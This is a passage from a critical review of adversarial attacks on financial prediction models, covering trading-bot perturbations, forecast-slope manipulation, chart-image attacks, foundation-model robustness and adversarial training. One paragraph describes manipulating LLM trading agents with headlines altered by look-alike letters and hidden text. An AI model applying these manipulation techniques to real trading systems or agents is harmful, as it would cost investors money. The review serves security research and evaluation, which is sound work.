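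The average change is 0.02 per cent of the price, and the average price of the block stays the same. But the trend depends on the differences between neighbouring prices, which are only cents, so these small changes turn it from flat to clearly rising.

### Six weeks of tests

Nehemya and colleagues trained three kinds of network on one-minute prices of large US shares up to 1 January 2018. One was a plain network with five hidden layers, one a convolutional network, and one a recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence. With no attack, they predicted the direction correctly about 67 per cent of the time. (The accuracies listed for Apple and IBM are identical to two decimal places for all three networks, which looks like a copying error.)

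The researchers built a separate pattern for each share and network, using 120 windows sampled from 2 to 4 January. The target prediction was always "up". They then tested each pattern, unchanged, on windows from the following six weeks. Each weekly test set had 100 windows before a rise and 100 before a fall.

In tests on Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple shares, the three networks classified 92 to 93 per cent of the altered windows as "up", a measure called the targeted fooling rate. The figure was 52 to 53 per cent with random noise of the same size and 51 to 52 per cent with unaltered prices. A wider test on fifteen shares in three price bands, from about 100 dollars to over 900, gave average targeted fooling rates of 90 to 94 per cent. The patterns in that test changed the closing price by 0.024 to 0.028 per cent on average, or about four cents on a 150-dollar share.

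That is a large effect for such a small change, and the comparison with random noise shows that the effect depends on the direction of the change. A pattern from the first days of January still worked about as well at the end of the month, so the attacker wouldn't need to recompute it often.

### Outputs that change and outputs that are wrong

A targeted fooling rate of 93 per cent doesn't mean that the attack changed 93 per cent of the outputs. About half of them were "up" already, because the test sets are balanced and the networks had little bias either way. The rate therefore starts near 50 per cent, not at zero. A more informative number is the share of "down" outputs that the attack turned into "up", which is roughly

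(rate after − rate before) / (100 − rate before)

For the plain network, the attack raised the average rate from 51.9 to 93.1 per cent, so it converted about 86 per cent of the outputs it needed to change.

Nehemya and colleagues also report an "untargeted fooling rate", defined as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies. The published rates can't fit this definition. Random noise has an average rate of 15 to 17 per cent, but the networks misclassify about 33 per cent of windows without noise, and adding noise is unlikely to halve the number of errors. In the first week of the attack, the plain network classified 99.3 per cent of the altered windows as "up". Only half of the windows preceded a rise, so at least 49.3 per cent of the outputs must have been wrong, but the published rate is 45.0 per cent. Ten of the eighteen published rates for the attack (three networks, six weeks)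 are lower than the smallest possible share of errors.

The published rates are consistent with a flip rate, the share of inputs on which the model's own output changes. In seventeen of the eighteen cases, the published rate is within half a point of the rise in the share of "up" outputs, as it should be if nearly every change went from "down" to "up". The exception is the 45.0 per cent just mentioned, which may be a misprint, since at least 47.8 per cent of the outputs must have changed.

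Reading the numbers as flip rates changes what they show about accuracy. The paper doesn't report accuracy on attacked prices, but the targeted rate gives a range for it. On balanced data, a network that outputs "up" 93 per cent of the time has an accuracy between 43 and 57 per cent. The attacked model is therefore close to one that always outputs "up", with an MCC near zero, rather than one that is reliably wrong. This suits an attacker who wants the model to buy.

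Second, random noise of a few cents altered about one output in six. It barely moved the targeted rate because changes from "up" to "down" and from "down" to "up" nearly cancelled out. A bot that reverses its prediction this often because of noise has a problem even if nobody attacks it.

### The market fall of February 2018

The attack was much less effective in the fifth week, 2 to 8 February 2018, when US share prices fell sharply. These are the results for the plain network, with the third column computed by the formula above.

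| Week | "Up" outputs, no attack (%) | "Up" outputs, attack (%) | "Down" outputs converted (%) | Outputs changed by random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 | 99.3 | 99 | 22 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 97.9 | 96 | 23 |
| 3 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 94 | 15 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 96.1 | 92 | 14 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 79.7 | 61 | 7 |
| 6 | 56.4 | 88.4 | 73 | 7 |

The targeted rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The decline was larger by the stricter measure, which counts only the outputs the attack had to change. The attack's failure rate on those outputs rose from 8 per cent in week 4 to 39 per cent in week 5.

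Nehemya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make a model predict a rise while the whole market is falling. That shouldn't affect random noise, which has no direction, yet the last column shows that noise lost about half of its effect in the same week and did not recover in the next. The effects may have weakened because prices swing more in a market fall, which makes a fixed change of a few cents small compared with swings of tens of cents. If so, a pattern that pushes towards "down" would also have done badly in week 5, but the researchers didn't test one.

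An attacker could presumably restore the effect by enlarging the pattern in proportion to the swings, and the larger pattern might be no more conspicuous than a small one in a calm market. But the attacker would have to know how large the swings will be, and a precomputed pattern is appealing because it doesn't require that knowledge.

### Three networks with the same eyes

Nehemya and colleagues also tested each pattern on the two networks it was not built for. On IBM and Apple shares, the targeted fooling rate was between 93 and 95 per cent for every pair, almost as high as on the original network. These rates are not directly comparable with the transfer rates of at most 38 per cent that Papernot and colleagues found for neural networks on handwritten digits, because a task with ten digits has no starting rate of 50 per cent.

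The three networks received the same 17 features, were trained on the same months of data for the same shares, and predicted the same thing. Nehemya and colleagues think the shared preprocessing explains why the attack transferred so well between them. The test therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the type of network, but it doesn't show what happens if the victim uses different features, longer windows or a chart image. A real attacker wouldn't know those details either.

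The transfer may also have a less alarming explanation. If a rising trend in the last few minutes makes a rise in the next five a little more likely, every good model trained on these features would have to respond to the trend, and a pattern that fakes one would move all of them. That would be closer to feeding a sound model false evidence than to exploiting a quirk of neural networks. The paper doesn't show which features the patterns changed most, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from false evidence. The victim loses money in either case, but training the network better would help only if the attack exploits a quirk.

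The paper also warns that an attack on a popular open-source bot could start a chain reaction across the market. None of its experiments includes a market in which bots respond to each other, so this warning is speculation.

### Daily prices and a single altered day

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, attacked a small one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides its filters along a series instead of across an image. The network used 30 days of Google share prices to predict whether to buy or sell, looking 14 days ahead. They trained it on prices from 2006 to 2014 and attacked it using later prices, up to 2018.

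The first attack, FGSM, raised the network's loss from 4.95 to 18.72 at its largest perturbation budget of 4.54 dollars, the average daily price change in the data. It also lowered accuracy, the MCC, and the profit in a simulation that traded on the network's outputs.

These losses are cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct class and very large when it is nearly certain of the wrong one. If the published figure is an average per prediction, as is usual, a model that gave both classes 50 per cent every time would have a loss of 0.69. The network's loss was already 4.95 before the attack, so it must often have been very confident and wrong. The attack made this worse, raising the loss to 18.72, but the increase does not show how many predictions the attack reversed. The unattacked network's loss also varied a great deal between training runs. When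 Gallagher and colleagues retrained it from new random weights for a different experiment, the loss was 2.65.

The second attack changes only one of the 30 values. It tries a change on each day in turn, runs the network each time, and keeps the change that raises the loss most. The allowed change was larger than FGSM's, at two standard deviations of the daily change, or about 10.4 dollars, which the researchers thought would still look normal to a person. The attack had roughly half the effect of FGSM on both the MCC and the simulated profit. FGSM changes all 30 values by up to 4.54 dollars each, or up to 136 dollars in total, which is about 13 times as much as the single change.

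*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in financial technology, presents a test on the same Google data and windows as evidence that altering one entry can flip a prediction while the series stays statistically plausible.

However, the network's inputs are daily price changes, so the budgets limit how far those changes can be altered, not how far the prices can. Raising one day's change by 10.4 dollars raises every later price in the window by the same amount. An attacker who alters only one price changes two inputs in opposite directions, which is a different attack from the one in the experiment. The discrepancy can be larger for FGSM, because altering thirty daily changes by 4.54 dollars in the same direction would move the last price by 136 dollars.

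In a third experiment, Gallagher and colleagues left the prices unchanged but swapped the buy and sell labels on the 10 per cent of training windows where the original model had traded worst. A new model trained on this data was only slightly less accurate than one trained on correct labels, but it lost 915 dollars in simulated trading, while the other made 2,748 dollars. Part of that gap may come from random variation between training runs, since they trained only one model of each kind. The comparison still illustrates that accuracy is a poor measure of financial damage, because a few very costly errors hardly affect it.

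### Forecasts with a false slope

Some models forecast a series of future prices instead of predicting a class. Making such a forecast less accurate isn't very useful to an attacker. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, argues that the attacker wants to control the forecast's slope, since a rising forecast could persuade someone to buy.

Luszczynski attacked N-HiTS, a forecasting network that combines predictions made at several time scales. The model was trained on ten years of daily prices from 360 large US companies to predict the next 20 days from the previous 100. The attacks altered 300 days of prices for each of 72 separate test companies, from which the model produced a continuous 200-day forecast. One attack steepens the line between the first and last points of the forecast, and the other steepens the line that best fits all of its points. Both take repeated gradient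 steps, like PGD, but they aim to steepen the forecast instead of increasing its error.

The table gives the results for a budget of 2 per cent of each share's median price. Slopes are in dollars per day.

| Attack | Average forecast error ($) | Slope between endpoints | Slope of best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Many-step attack that raises the error | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
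| Endpoint attack, upward | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Endpoint attack, downward | 2.23 | −0.000 | 0.018 |
| Best-fit attack, upward | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Best-fit attack, downward | 2.71 | 0.016 | −0.005 |

The ordinary attack increased the error by more than half and left both slopes almost unchanged. The endpoint attack doubled the slope it targeted while adding only 11 cents to the average error. Anyone who monitors such a model by its forecast error would hardly notice the attack. Smaller budgets also worked. At 0.5 per cent, each attack raised the slope it targeted by about a third. A detector that Luszczynski trained to spot the altered series did little better than guessing.

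Some of this effect requires no flaw in the network. Suppose a simple forecast sets tomorrow's price equal to today's. On a 100-dollar share, an attacker who can alter prices by up to 2 per cent could lower the start of that forecast by 2 dollars and raise its end by 2 dollars, adding 0.02 dollars per day to its slope over 200 days. The endpoint attack added an average of 0.034 dollars per day across shares with different prices. N-HiTS probably amplified the change, and a comparison with the simple forecast would have shown by how much.

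### What the attacker has to control

The experiments assume very different levels of access. Luszczynski used white-box attacks, as did Gallagher and colleagues, so the attacker in both cases has access to the model's weights as well as its input. Gallagher and colleagues defend this by pointing to malicious employees, network breaches and stolen data. That is fair, but an employee who can read the model and alter its input could often do something simpler, such as changing the orders. The attack by Nehemya and colleagues requires only control of the feed and a good guess at the features. They assume that whoever controls the prediction controls the trade, although they also describe a separate component that turns predictions into orders under risk limits.

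A moving window creates another difficulty. If a bot makes a new prediction every minute, each price appears in 25 windows. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that most attacks on time series ignore this overlap and compute a separate change for every window. The same moment would then need several contradictory values, but a value is fixed once the model has received it.

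A universal pattern is fixed, so it can fit every window in turn only if it adds the same amount to every minute. Suppose it instead adds 4 cents to the newest minute of a window and 3 cents to the one before. The newest price goes out with 4 cents added. A minute later, that price is the second newest and should have 3 cents added, but the bot has already received it with 4. Adding the same amount to every minute leaves the standard deviations and trends unchanged and hardly affects the returns, so such a pattern would do practically nothing.

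The attack is still possible under narrower conditions. An attacker who wants to influence one decision at a chosen minute can start the pattern 24 minutes earlier. A bot that predicts only every five minutes is vulnerable to a pattern that repeats every five minutes, such as the tilt in the made-up prices above. If the bot downloads the whole window again for each prediction, the attacker can alter each download separately, although two downloads would then show different prices for the same minute. Nehemya and colleagues tested sampled windows one at a time, so their 93 per cent success rate applies to single decisions. A bot under continuous attack could be much harder to steer.

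Su and colleagues show that consistent changes can still do some harm. They allowed a single change to each moment's value, of up to 10 per cent, and combined the gradients from all the windows containing that moment. On data from electricity transformers, this raised the squared error of four forecasting models by an average of 10.9 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for PGD adapted to the same rule. The effect is modest given that the permitted changes were several hundred times the size of the four-cent patterns, but electrical readings and share prices differ too much for a direct comparison.

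Luszczynski's attack avoids contradictions because it produces one altered series for all windows. It uses the prices of all 300 days to choose the change for the first day, but nobody in a live market has the later prices yet. The attack therefore suits someone who tampers with a stored price history that a model will read later. Attackers without access to the data would have to trade in the market to change its prices, and they face other limits.

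The security concern has spread from price models to trading agents built on large language models, which read news as well as prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of such agents, reports an experiment in which altering headlines on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.70. In another experiment, a rival shifted an agent's pricing by changing how market data was presented, without changing the numbers. The survey also found that the studies it groups under data access don't record which inputs each decision used and where they came from. A firm without such a record would struggle to show that its bot had received a price four cents away from the exchange price.

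## The view that perturbation is a test of the model

The main doubts about the attacks on trading bots are about who could alter the feed, when, and with what knowledge of the model. Some researchers avoid these doubts by leaving out the attacker. They search for the most damaging small change because it shows how a model behaves at its worst, whether or not anyone would make that change. Ma (2026) applies this idea to images of the gold price in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, and explicitly makes no claim about "a realistic financial adversary".

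### Worst cases without an attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to robustness testing, makes the general argument. It lists defence against attackers as only one of several reasons to run attacks. Another is that random testing misses rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, someone who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and will probably conclude that the model never fails. A deliberate search may find the failure quickly. If even a strong search finds nothing, random disturbances are unlikely to make the model fail either.

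A successful search for an adversarial perturbation shows that a bad input exists, but not how often the model will receive one. In the share-price tests of Nehemya and colleagues, a chosen pattern affected the model far more than random noise of the same size. A model's worst-case performance can be much worse than its typical performance, which is mostly what matters to a trader whom nobody is attacking.

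Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the idea into a formula. An ordinary test estimates the average loss L(θ, x, y) over inputs x with correct labels y. The adversarial risk replaces each loss with the worst one nearby:

adversarial risk = average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of useful size. An attack such as PGD finds some bad x′, which may not be the worst, so the measured risk may be too low but not too high. A network that fails the test has the weakness, but one that passes may have it too.

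White-box attacks are the natural choice for this purpose, since people who test their own model have its weights. They still have to state the attack's perturbation budget and goal. Carlini and colleagues point out that without these, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Their guide gives a third reason for running attacks, which is to compare machines with people. The comparison works for pattern labels such as Morning Star, but not for predictions of tomorrow's gold price.

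### Two pictures of one gold price

Ma used daily prices and volumes from the Shanghai Gold Exchange between September 2005 and August 2025. Each input covers 15 trading days, and the network predicts whether the next day's close will be higher than the last one in the window. A program draws every window twice, as two grey images of 256 by 256 pixels:

- The chart has a bar for each day's prices in the upper three-quarters and a bar for each day's volume below.
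- The indicator image is a grid with 15 rows and 15 columns. Each row is a technical indicator, a formula that traders apply to past prices and volumes, such as a moving average. Each column is a day. The program rescales every row so that its lowest value in the window is black and its highest is white, then enlarges the grid until each cell is about 17 pixels wide.

Both images come from the same data, so a difference between them can't arise from mismatched dates or from one source having better information.

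Neighbouring windows share up to 14 of their 15 days, so random assignment would put nearly identical windows in the training and test sets. Ma therefore trained on the oldest blocks of days, tuned on later ones, tested on the newest, and left a gap of at least 20 trading days between the groups.

Ma also removed the windows that preceded a small price move, because a rise of 0.01 per cent is too small to count as a meaningful rise. The average MCC across all the neural networks was −0.002 with no filter, 0.082 when the next day's move had to be at least 0.6 per cent, 0.092 at 0.8 per cent and 0.030 at 1 per cent. The attacks use the 0.6 per cent filter, which keeps 1,989 of 4,839 windows and leaves 279 for testing after the split. Traders can't apply this filter live because it depends on the next day's price. Ma says so clearly and calls the filtered data an offline benchmark. Ma also chose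 the threshold after seeing how the networks scored at each setting, which probably inflates the scores a little.

The study compares a small network with three convolutional layers to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer vision network that had learned to classify photographs before Ma trained it on gold. Ma trained every version eight times from different random seeds and reported the average.

With no attack, most versions had a low MCC at this filter setting, between 0.02 and 0.13. Over 279 test days, the MCC of a network with no skill has a standard error of about 1/√279, or 0.06, so it could reach 0.12 or −0.12 by chance. Averaging eight networks removes only part of this chance variation, because all eight predict the same 279 days.

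### A quarter of a grey level

The pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Ma ran FGSM and ten-step PGD with budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 grey level. These are the average MCCs under PGD for networks that received only one of the two images.

| Network and image | No attack | 0.25 grey level | 1 grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Small network, indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
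| ResNet, chart | 0.019 | −0.443 | −0.952 |
| ResNet, indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |

If rises and falls are about equally common, and the network predicts each about equally often, its accuracy is roughly (1 + MCC) / 2. On the indicator images, the small network's accuracy falls from about 54 per cent to 51 per cent under a perturbation of a quarter of a grey level, and to 41 per cent under one of a full grey level. The first drop removes 70 per cent of its MCC, but amounts to about eight fewer correct predictions over the 279 test days. ResNet's accuracy falls from 54 per cent to almost zero at the smallest perturbation budget.

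This is the best evidence for using attacks as a test. The two networks score almost the same on unaltered indicator images, 0.079 and 0.082, so accuracy gives almost no basis for choosing between them. Under attack, one network's outputs are far easier to change than the other's. That difference is much too large to be due to chance, while the difference in scores on unaltered images could be.

It is unclear why ResNet is so fragile. Possible reasons are that it is deeper than the small network, that it was pretrained on photographs, and that Ma allowed its training to stop much earlier. Ma loosely attributes the pattern to how the images are drawn and how each network processes them. Training a ResNet from scratch on the gold images would show whether the pretraining is the cause.

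### How a near-chance model reaches −1

A model with almost no skill can fall to an MCC of −1 because the attack uses the true labels. Without them, getting every prediction wrong would be as hard as getting every one right. Ma's version of PGD increases the loss against the true label, which is what the gold price did the next day. This pushes the network toward the wrong answer, even when its prediction was already wrong. If the network is sensitive enough, no true positives or true negatives remain, and the formula for the MCC reduces to −(FP × FN) / (FP × FN), which is −1.

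A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that knowledge. A network classifies 100 days before a rise and 100 before a fall, and is right on 54 of each. An attack can make the network produce any output.

| What the attack does | Correct before a rise | Correct before a fall | MCC | Outputs changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 54 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Pushes away from the true answer | 0 | 0 | −1 | 54 |
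| Pushes away from the network's own output | 46 | 46 | −0.08 | 100 |
| Pushes towards "up" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The network is equally fragile in the last three rows, but its MCC ranges from −1 to 0. Reversing every output only changes the sign of the MCC, so it barely changes a score that was close to zero. Only the attack that uses tomorrow's price can reach −1, and anyone who knew that price would have more profitable uses for it than altering a chart.

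Ma's "worst-case drop" of 1.082 for ResNet on indicators doesn't measure lost skill. The network's score was 0.082 before the attack, and the remaining 1.0 of the drop comes from the answers the attack was given. A network that guesses at random could also fall to −1, provided its guesses depend on the image. A network that always outputs "up" would be useless but perfectly robust, because its score would stay at 0 under any attack.

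The result does establish that ResNet is sensitive. To bring its MCC to −0.999, the attack must have reversed practically every correct prediction with a perturbation of a quarter of a grey level. A flip rate, the share of predictions that the attack changes, would show this more directly. It needs no labels, so Ma could also have measured it on the 699 test windows of the unfiltered data. The study attacks models on filtered data because a robustness comparison is less informative when all the scores are near chance. That is true of MCCs, but a flip rate works as well on a model with no skill as on a good one.

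### Whether pixel tests predict failures in use

The argument about rare failures assumes that the search covers the kinds of disturbance a model may encounter. This is reasonable for photographs, because a camera adds a little noise to every pixel. But in normal use this network would never receive the inputs that broke it, because Ma's images come from a drawing program that always produces the same pixels from the same prices. The program also stores the images as whole grey levels, so saving an altered picture would erase a quarter-level change.

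Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on each pixel are a poor match for real threats, but they argue that a model which fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. It is hard to be that confident about charts, because a change in price moves many pixels together, in patterns set by the drawing program, and these may not be the patterns the network is sensitive to. How grey levels correspond to prices is a separate question. For now, Ma's results are useful for ranking networks under one common test, but they are weak evidence of how any of them would behave when a price is slightly off. It would take little extra work to get better evidence by moving the last close by the smallest possible amount, redrawing both images and counting the changed outputs.

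### Attacks on one view and on both

Giving a network both the chart and the indicator image might make it more robust, since either could compensate for damage to the other. Ma tried two ways of combining them. Early fusion stacks the images like the colour channels of a photograph, and one network processes the stack. Late fusion gives each image its own network, or branch, and a final layer makes the prediction from both branches' features.

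Even without an attack, combining the images did not always help. With a weaker filter of 0.4 per cent, the small network had an MCC of 0.107 on the indicators alone and −0.020 with the chart stacked on top. At 0.6 per cent, late fusion scored higher than early fusion (0.127 against 0.089 for the small network), but at 0.8 per cent early fusion scored slightly higher.

The next table shows the MCC under PGD at one full grey level, with the 0.6 per cent filter. Its late-fusion networks were trained with an extra penalty for disagreement between the branches, which is why the small network starts at 0.121.

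| Network | No attack | Chart attacked | Indicators attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Small, late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |
| ResNet, late fusion | 0.095 | −0.774 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Ma concludes that late fusion helps when an attack changes only one image, because the other branch still has good evidence, but that attacks on both images remain a problem. For the small network, the clearest case is an attack on the indicators, which leaves an MCC of 0.084, and 0.048 at two grey levels. When the attack changes both images, the MCC falls below zero at one grey level.

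Late fusion performs a little better than this conclusion suggests. Under the attack on both images, the small network loses 0.41 with early fusion and 0.19 with late fusion, so late fusion roughly halves the loss there as well. For ResNet, the type of fusion makes little difference. In a repeat with the 0.8 per cent filter, a quarter-level attack on the indicators took ResNet to −0.83 with early fusion and a slightly worse −0.94 with late fusion.

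Redundancy may explain the small network's resistance, but a simpler possibility is that the network mostly ignores the indicators. This would explain why attacking the chart reduces its performance four times as much as attacking the indicators. Ma gave each branch its own output layer and found that these outputs had MCCs close to zero. From this Ma infers that the predictive signal arises mainly when the final layer combines the two sets of features. But training never compared the branch outputs with the correct answers. It only rewarded them for agreeing with each other, which they did by giving "up" and "down" nearly 50 per cent each. Their MCCs would have been near zero however much useful information the branches contained. Replacing each day's indicator image with one from another day, and then doing the same with the charts, would show which image the network depends on.

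### The same test on general forecasting models

Since about 2023, several companies and universities have released time-series foundation models. These networks learn from large collections of series of many kinds and can then forecast a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them and described their aim as diagnostic. (This is a different team from the one that compared chart images of exchange-traded funds.)

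The eight datasets covered energy, traffic, web services, weather, births and sales, but none contained financial prices. Each model received 128 past values. The attack budget limited the share of those values that could be changed, from a quarter to all of them, and the size of each change, from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. Variance is an odd measure to use here because it depends on the unit of measurement. On a series rescaled to a variance of 1, the largest budget lets every value move by a full standard deviation, which is not a subtle change.

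The true future is unknown when a forecast is made, so Zhang and colleagues pushed each forecast away from the model's original forecast. The attack therefore uses no answers that a real observer would lack, which avoids the problem with Ma's −1. They also ran targeted attacks, which pulled the forecast towards a flipped, stretched or drifting version of itself.

PGD raised the forecast error of TimesFM, a model from Google, far more than that of the other three models on which it could run. Averaged over the budgets, the error rose by 15 to 49 times its original size for TimesFM, depending on the dataset, and by 0.04 to 1.6 times for the others. TimesFM was also among the most accurate models on unaltered data, so accuracy was again a poor guide to sensitivity. The input values closest to the forecast mattered most, much as the last few days matter most to the chart network of Jiang and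 colleagues. Longer inputs improved forecasts on unaltered data but gave the attack more values to alter.

The December 2025 revision adds that perturbations built on one of these models transfer poorly to the others, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that each model has its own failure modes. Perturbations transferred almost completely between the three networks of Nehemya and colleagues, but those networks shared their features and training data. If transfer is usually weak between models built by different teams, testing one model is a poor guide to the robustness of another, and each model needs to be tested separately.

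There is one direct comparison for financial series. *RobustFTS*, which proposes a defence for price-prediction models, reports in its abstract that, for intraday and next-day forecasts, two foundation models (Lag-Llama and TimeGPT) were 18 to 21 percentage points more vulnerable than networks built for the task.

The test can also compare periods instead of models. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) trained separate financial models on calm and stressed economic periods and attacked both with the same budget. The attack reduced the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, almost twice as much for the stress-period models. Before the attack, both sets of models had an AUROC of about 1, which is nearly perfect and far higher than that of the price models discussed here, so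 the result may not carry over to them. The result also doesn't contradict Nehemya and colleagues' finding that their attack was weaker during the market fall of February 2018, because that attack used a fixed pattern on models trained before the fall.

### When the attack is too weak to be a test

TimeMoE, one of the six foundation models, looked fairly robust to PGD but was less robust to SimBA on all eight datasets. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries small changes in random directions and keeps those that increase the error. On the weather data, SimBA raised the error by 41 per cent and PGD by 4 per cent. PGD uses the model's weights and SimBA doesn't, so PGD should do at least as much damage. Since it did less, something must be wrong with the gradients it follows.

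TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this switching disrupts the gradient, although their first version also lists such sparse designs among those that may improve robustness. The black-box results suggest that, at least for TimeMoE, the cause is disrupted gradients rather than real robustness. Two other models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort values into bins. A small change within a bin doesn't affect the output, so ordinary gradients are useless and PGD couldn't test these models.

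Vision researchers found in 2018 that a defence can make bad inputs harder to find without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had just appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless, through rounding steps, added randomness or very deep chains of computation. Better attacks still found bad inputs, breaking six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly. Uesato and colleagues found the same with attacks that need no gradients. One defence had kept 75 per cent accuracy on photographs in its original evaluation, and their attack reduced that to zero.

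Athalye and colleagues list four warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds bad inputs that the gradient attack missed.

TimeMoE shows the second. The attack on Ma's ResNet can't be much too weak, because it already reaches −1. It is less clear that the attack on the small network is strong enough. Ma's PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Ma repeated the attack from several random starting points at two grey levels and found no worse scores, which is reassuring, but that check covered only the small late-fusion networks. Some of the gap between the small network and ResNet could still come from the attack being better suited to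 one than the other.

The same difficulty arises when Ma's test is run on prices instead of pixels. A chart-drawing program rounds prices to whole pixels, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues handle such steps by running the real program forwards and using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

A tester can also check the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying a model so that it has known adversarial examples, then testing whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses them, its failure to find others is no evidence that the model is robust.

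## The view that training and filtering can repair the weakness

Researchers have tried to repair fragile price models mainly by training the network on perturbed data or by putting a filter in front of it that rejects suspicious inputs. Defences have developed more slowly than attacks. *When AI Meets Wall Street* compares the share-price attacks of Gallagher and colleagues with attacks on transaction records, and notes that neither line of work includes an effective detector or defence.

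Researchers often claim both that training on perturbed data helps a model predict ordinary prices and that it makes the model harder to attack. They can test the first claim on unaltered prices from a later period. Testing the second requires an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, because a defence can stop a standard attack and still fail against a slightly different one, as Athalye and colleagues showed for image defences.

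### Perturbing what the network has learned

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, were mainly interested in prediction. They noticed that a network's error fell steadily on its training data but hardly changed on later data. Their explanation was that a recorded price is only one of many that trading could have produced at about the same moment, so a network that fits the recorded prices too closely learns chance variation. Training on slightly different values as well should make it learn more general patterns.

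Their network reads 11 features of each day's prices in order, keeps a running memory of them, and gives some days more weight than others. The result is a list of learned features, e, from which the last layer computes a score. A positive score means "up". The training program perturbs e instead of the prices, because this is faster and avoids unpredictable interactions between changes to different days:

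e′ = e + ε · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the learned features and ‖g‖ is its length, so the perturbation always has length ε. The network trains on both versions of each example:

total loss = Σ l(y, ŷ) + β Σ l(y, ŷ′) + (α/2) ‖Θ‖²

The label y is 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, ŷ is the score on the original example, and ŷ′ is the score on the perturbed one. The loss l(y, ŷ) is max(0, 1 − yŷ), which is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. β sets how much the perturbed examples count, and the last term keeps the network's weights Θ small.

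Feng and colleagues used two sets of daily prices. ACL18 covers 88 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 2015, with the last three months for testing. KDD17 covers 50 US shares from 2007 to 2016, with the last year for testing. The researchers kept only days followed by a rise of at least 0.55 per cent or a fall of at least 0.5 per cent, a filter that a live trader can't apply.

| Model | ACL18 accuracy (%) | ACL18 MCC | KDD17 accuracy (%) | KDD17 MCC |
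|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet, an earlier model | 54.96 | 0.017 | 51.93 | 0.034 |
| Their network, ordinary training | 54.90 | 0.104 | 51.94 | 0.026 |
| Their network, random noise added | 55.08 | 0.110 | 52.43 | 0.041 |
| Their network, adversarial training | 57.20 | 0.148 | 53.05 | 0.052 |

The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 3.11 per cent over StockNet, which corresponds to gains of 2.2 and 1.1 percentage points. The gains over the same network with ordinary training are almost identical. They are worth having in a field where most models are close to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the large number of predictions might make it seem, because the ACL18 test covers only about 64 trading days and shares tend to rise and fall together.

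Adversarial training also outperformed training with random noise, which Feng and colleagues took as a sign that the direction of the perturbation matters. However, they added the noise to the inputs and the adversarial perturbation to the learned features, so the comparison changes both the type of perturbation and where it is applied.

Because the last layer is linear, the perturbation moves every score towards the wrong answer by the same amount, ε‖w‖, where w is the vector of weights in that layer. On later data, the trained network's scores lay between about −0.6 and 0.6. If its training scores also stayed between −1 and 1, the loss on each perturbed example was 1 − yŷ + ε‖w‖. Adding the perturbed examples would then give prediction errors more weight relative to the term that keeps Θ small, and penalise large weights in the last layer. Both are ordinary tuning adjustments that may well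 improve predictions, but neither trains the earlier layers on altered prices.

Feng and colleagues tested resistance to attack with the same one-step perturbation of the learned features that they used in training. On ACL18, the ordinary network lost about 4.3 times as much accuracy as the adversarially trained one, and 6.3 times as much of its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They computed the perturbation from the gradient of the loss. One such step is enough to find the worst change to the input of a linear layer, so a more sophisticated attack on the same features would not have done more damage.

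An attacker can change prices but can't directly change the network's learned features, and the test doesn't measure how far a change of a few cents would move e. A network could pass the test by making its learned features larger. Its scores would rise while the attack's budget stayed the same, but every prediction would be as easy to reverse through the prices as before. Adversarial training did widen the range of scores, from about −0.2 to 0.3 before training to about −0.6 to 0.6 after.

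### Training a network to be sensitive

Cheng, Huang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Perturbations Help Reduce Investment Risks?*, deliberately made a network sensitive to some perturbations. Their method, split variational adversarial training, is meant for networks that rank shares by expected return. In their simulations, a trader buys the top five each day and sells them the next. The training program computes the loss on a perturbed version of each share's data, Lᵢ′, and weights it by the share's actual return rᵢ:

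adversarial loss = Σ rᵢ Lᵢ′

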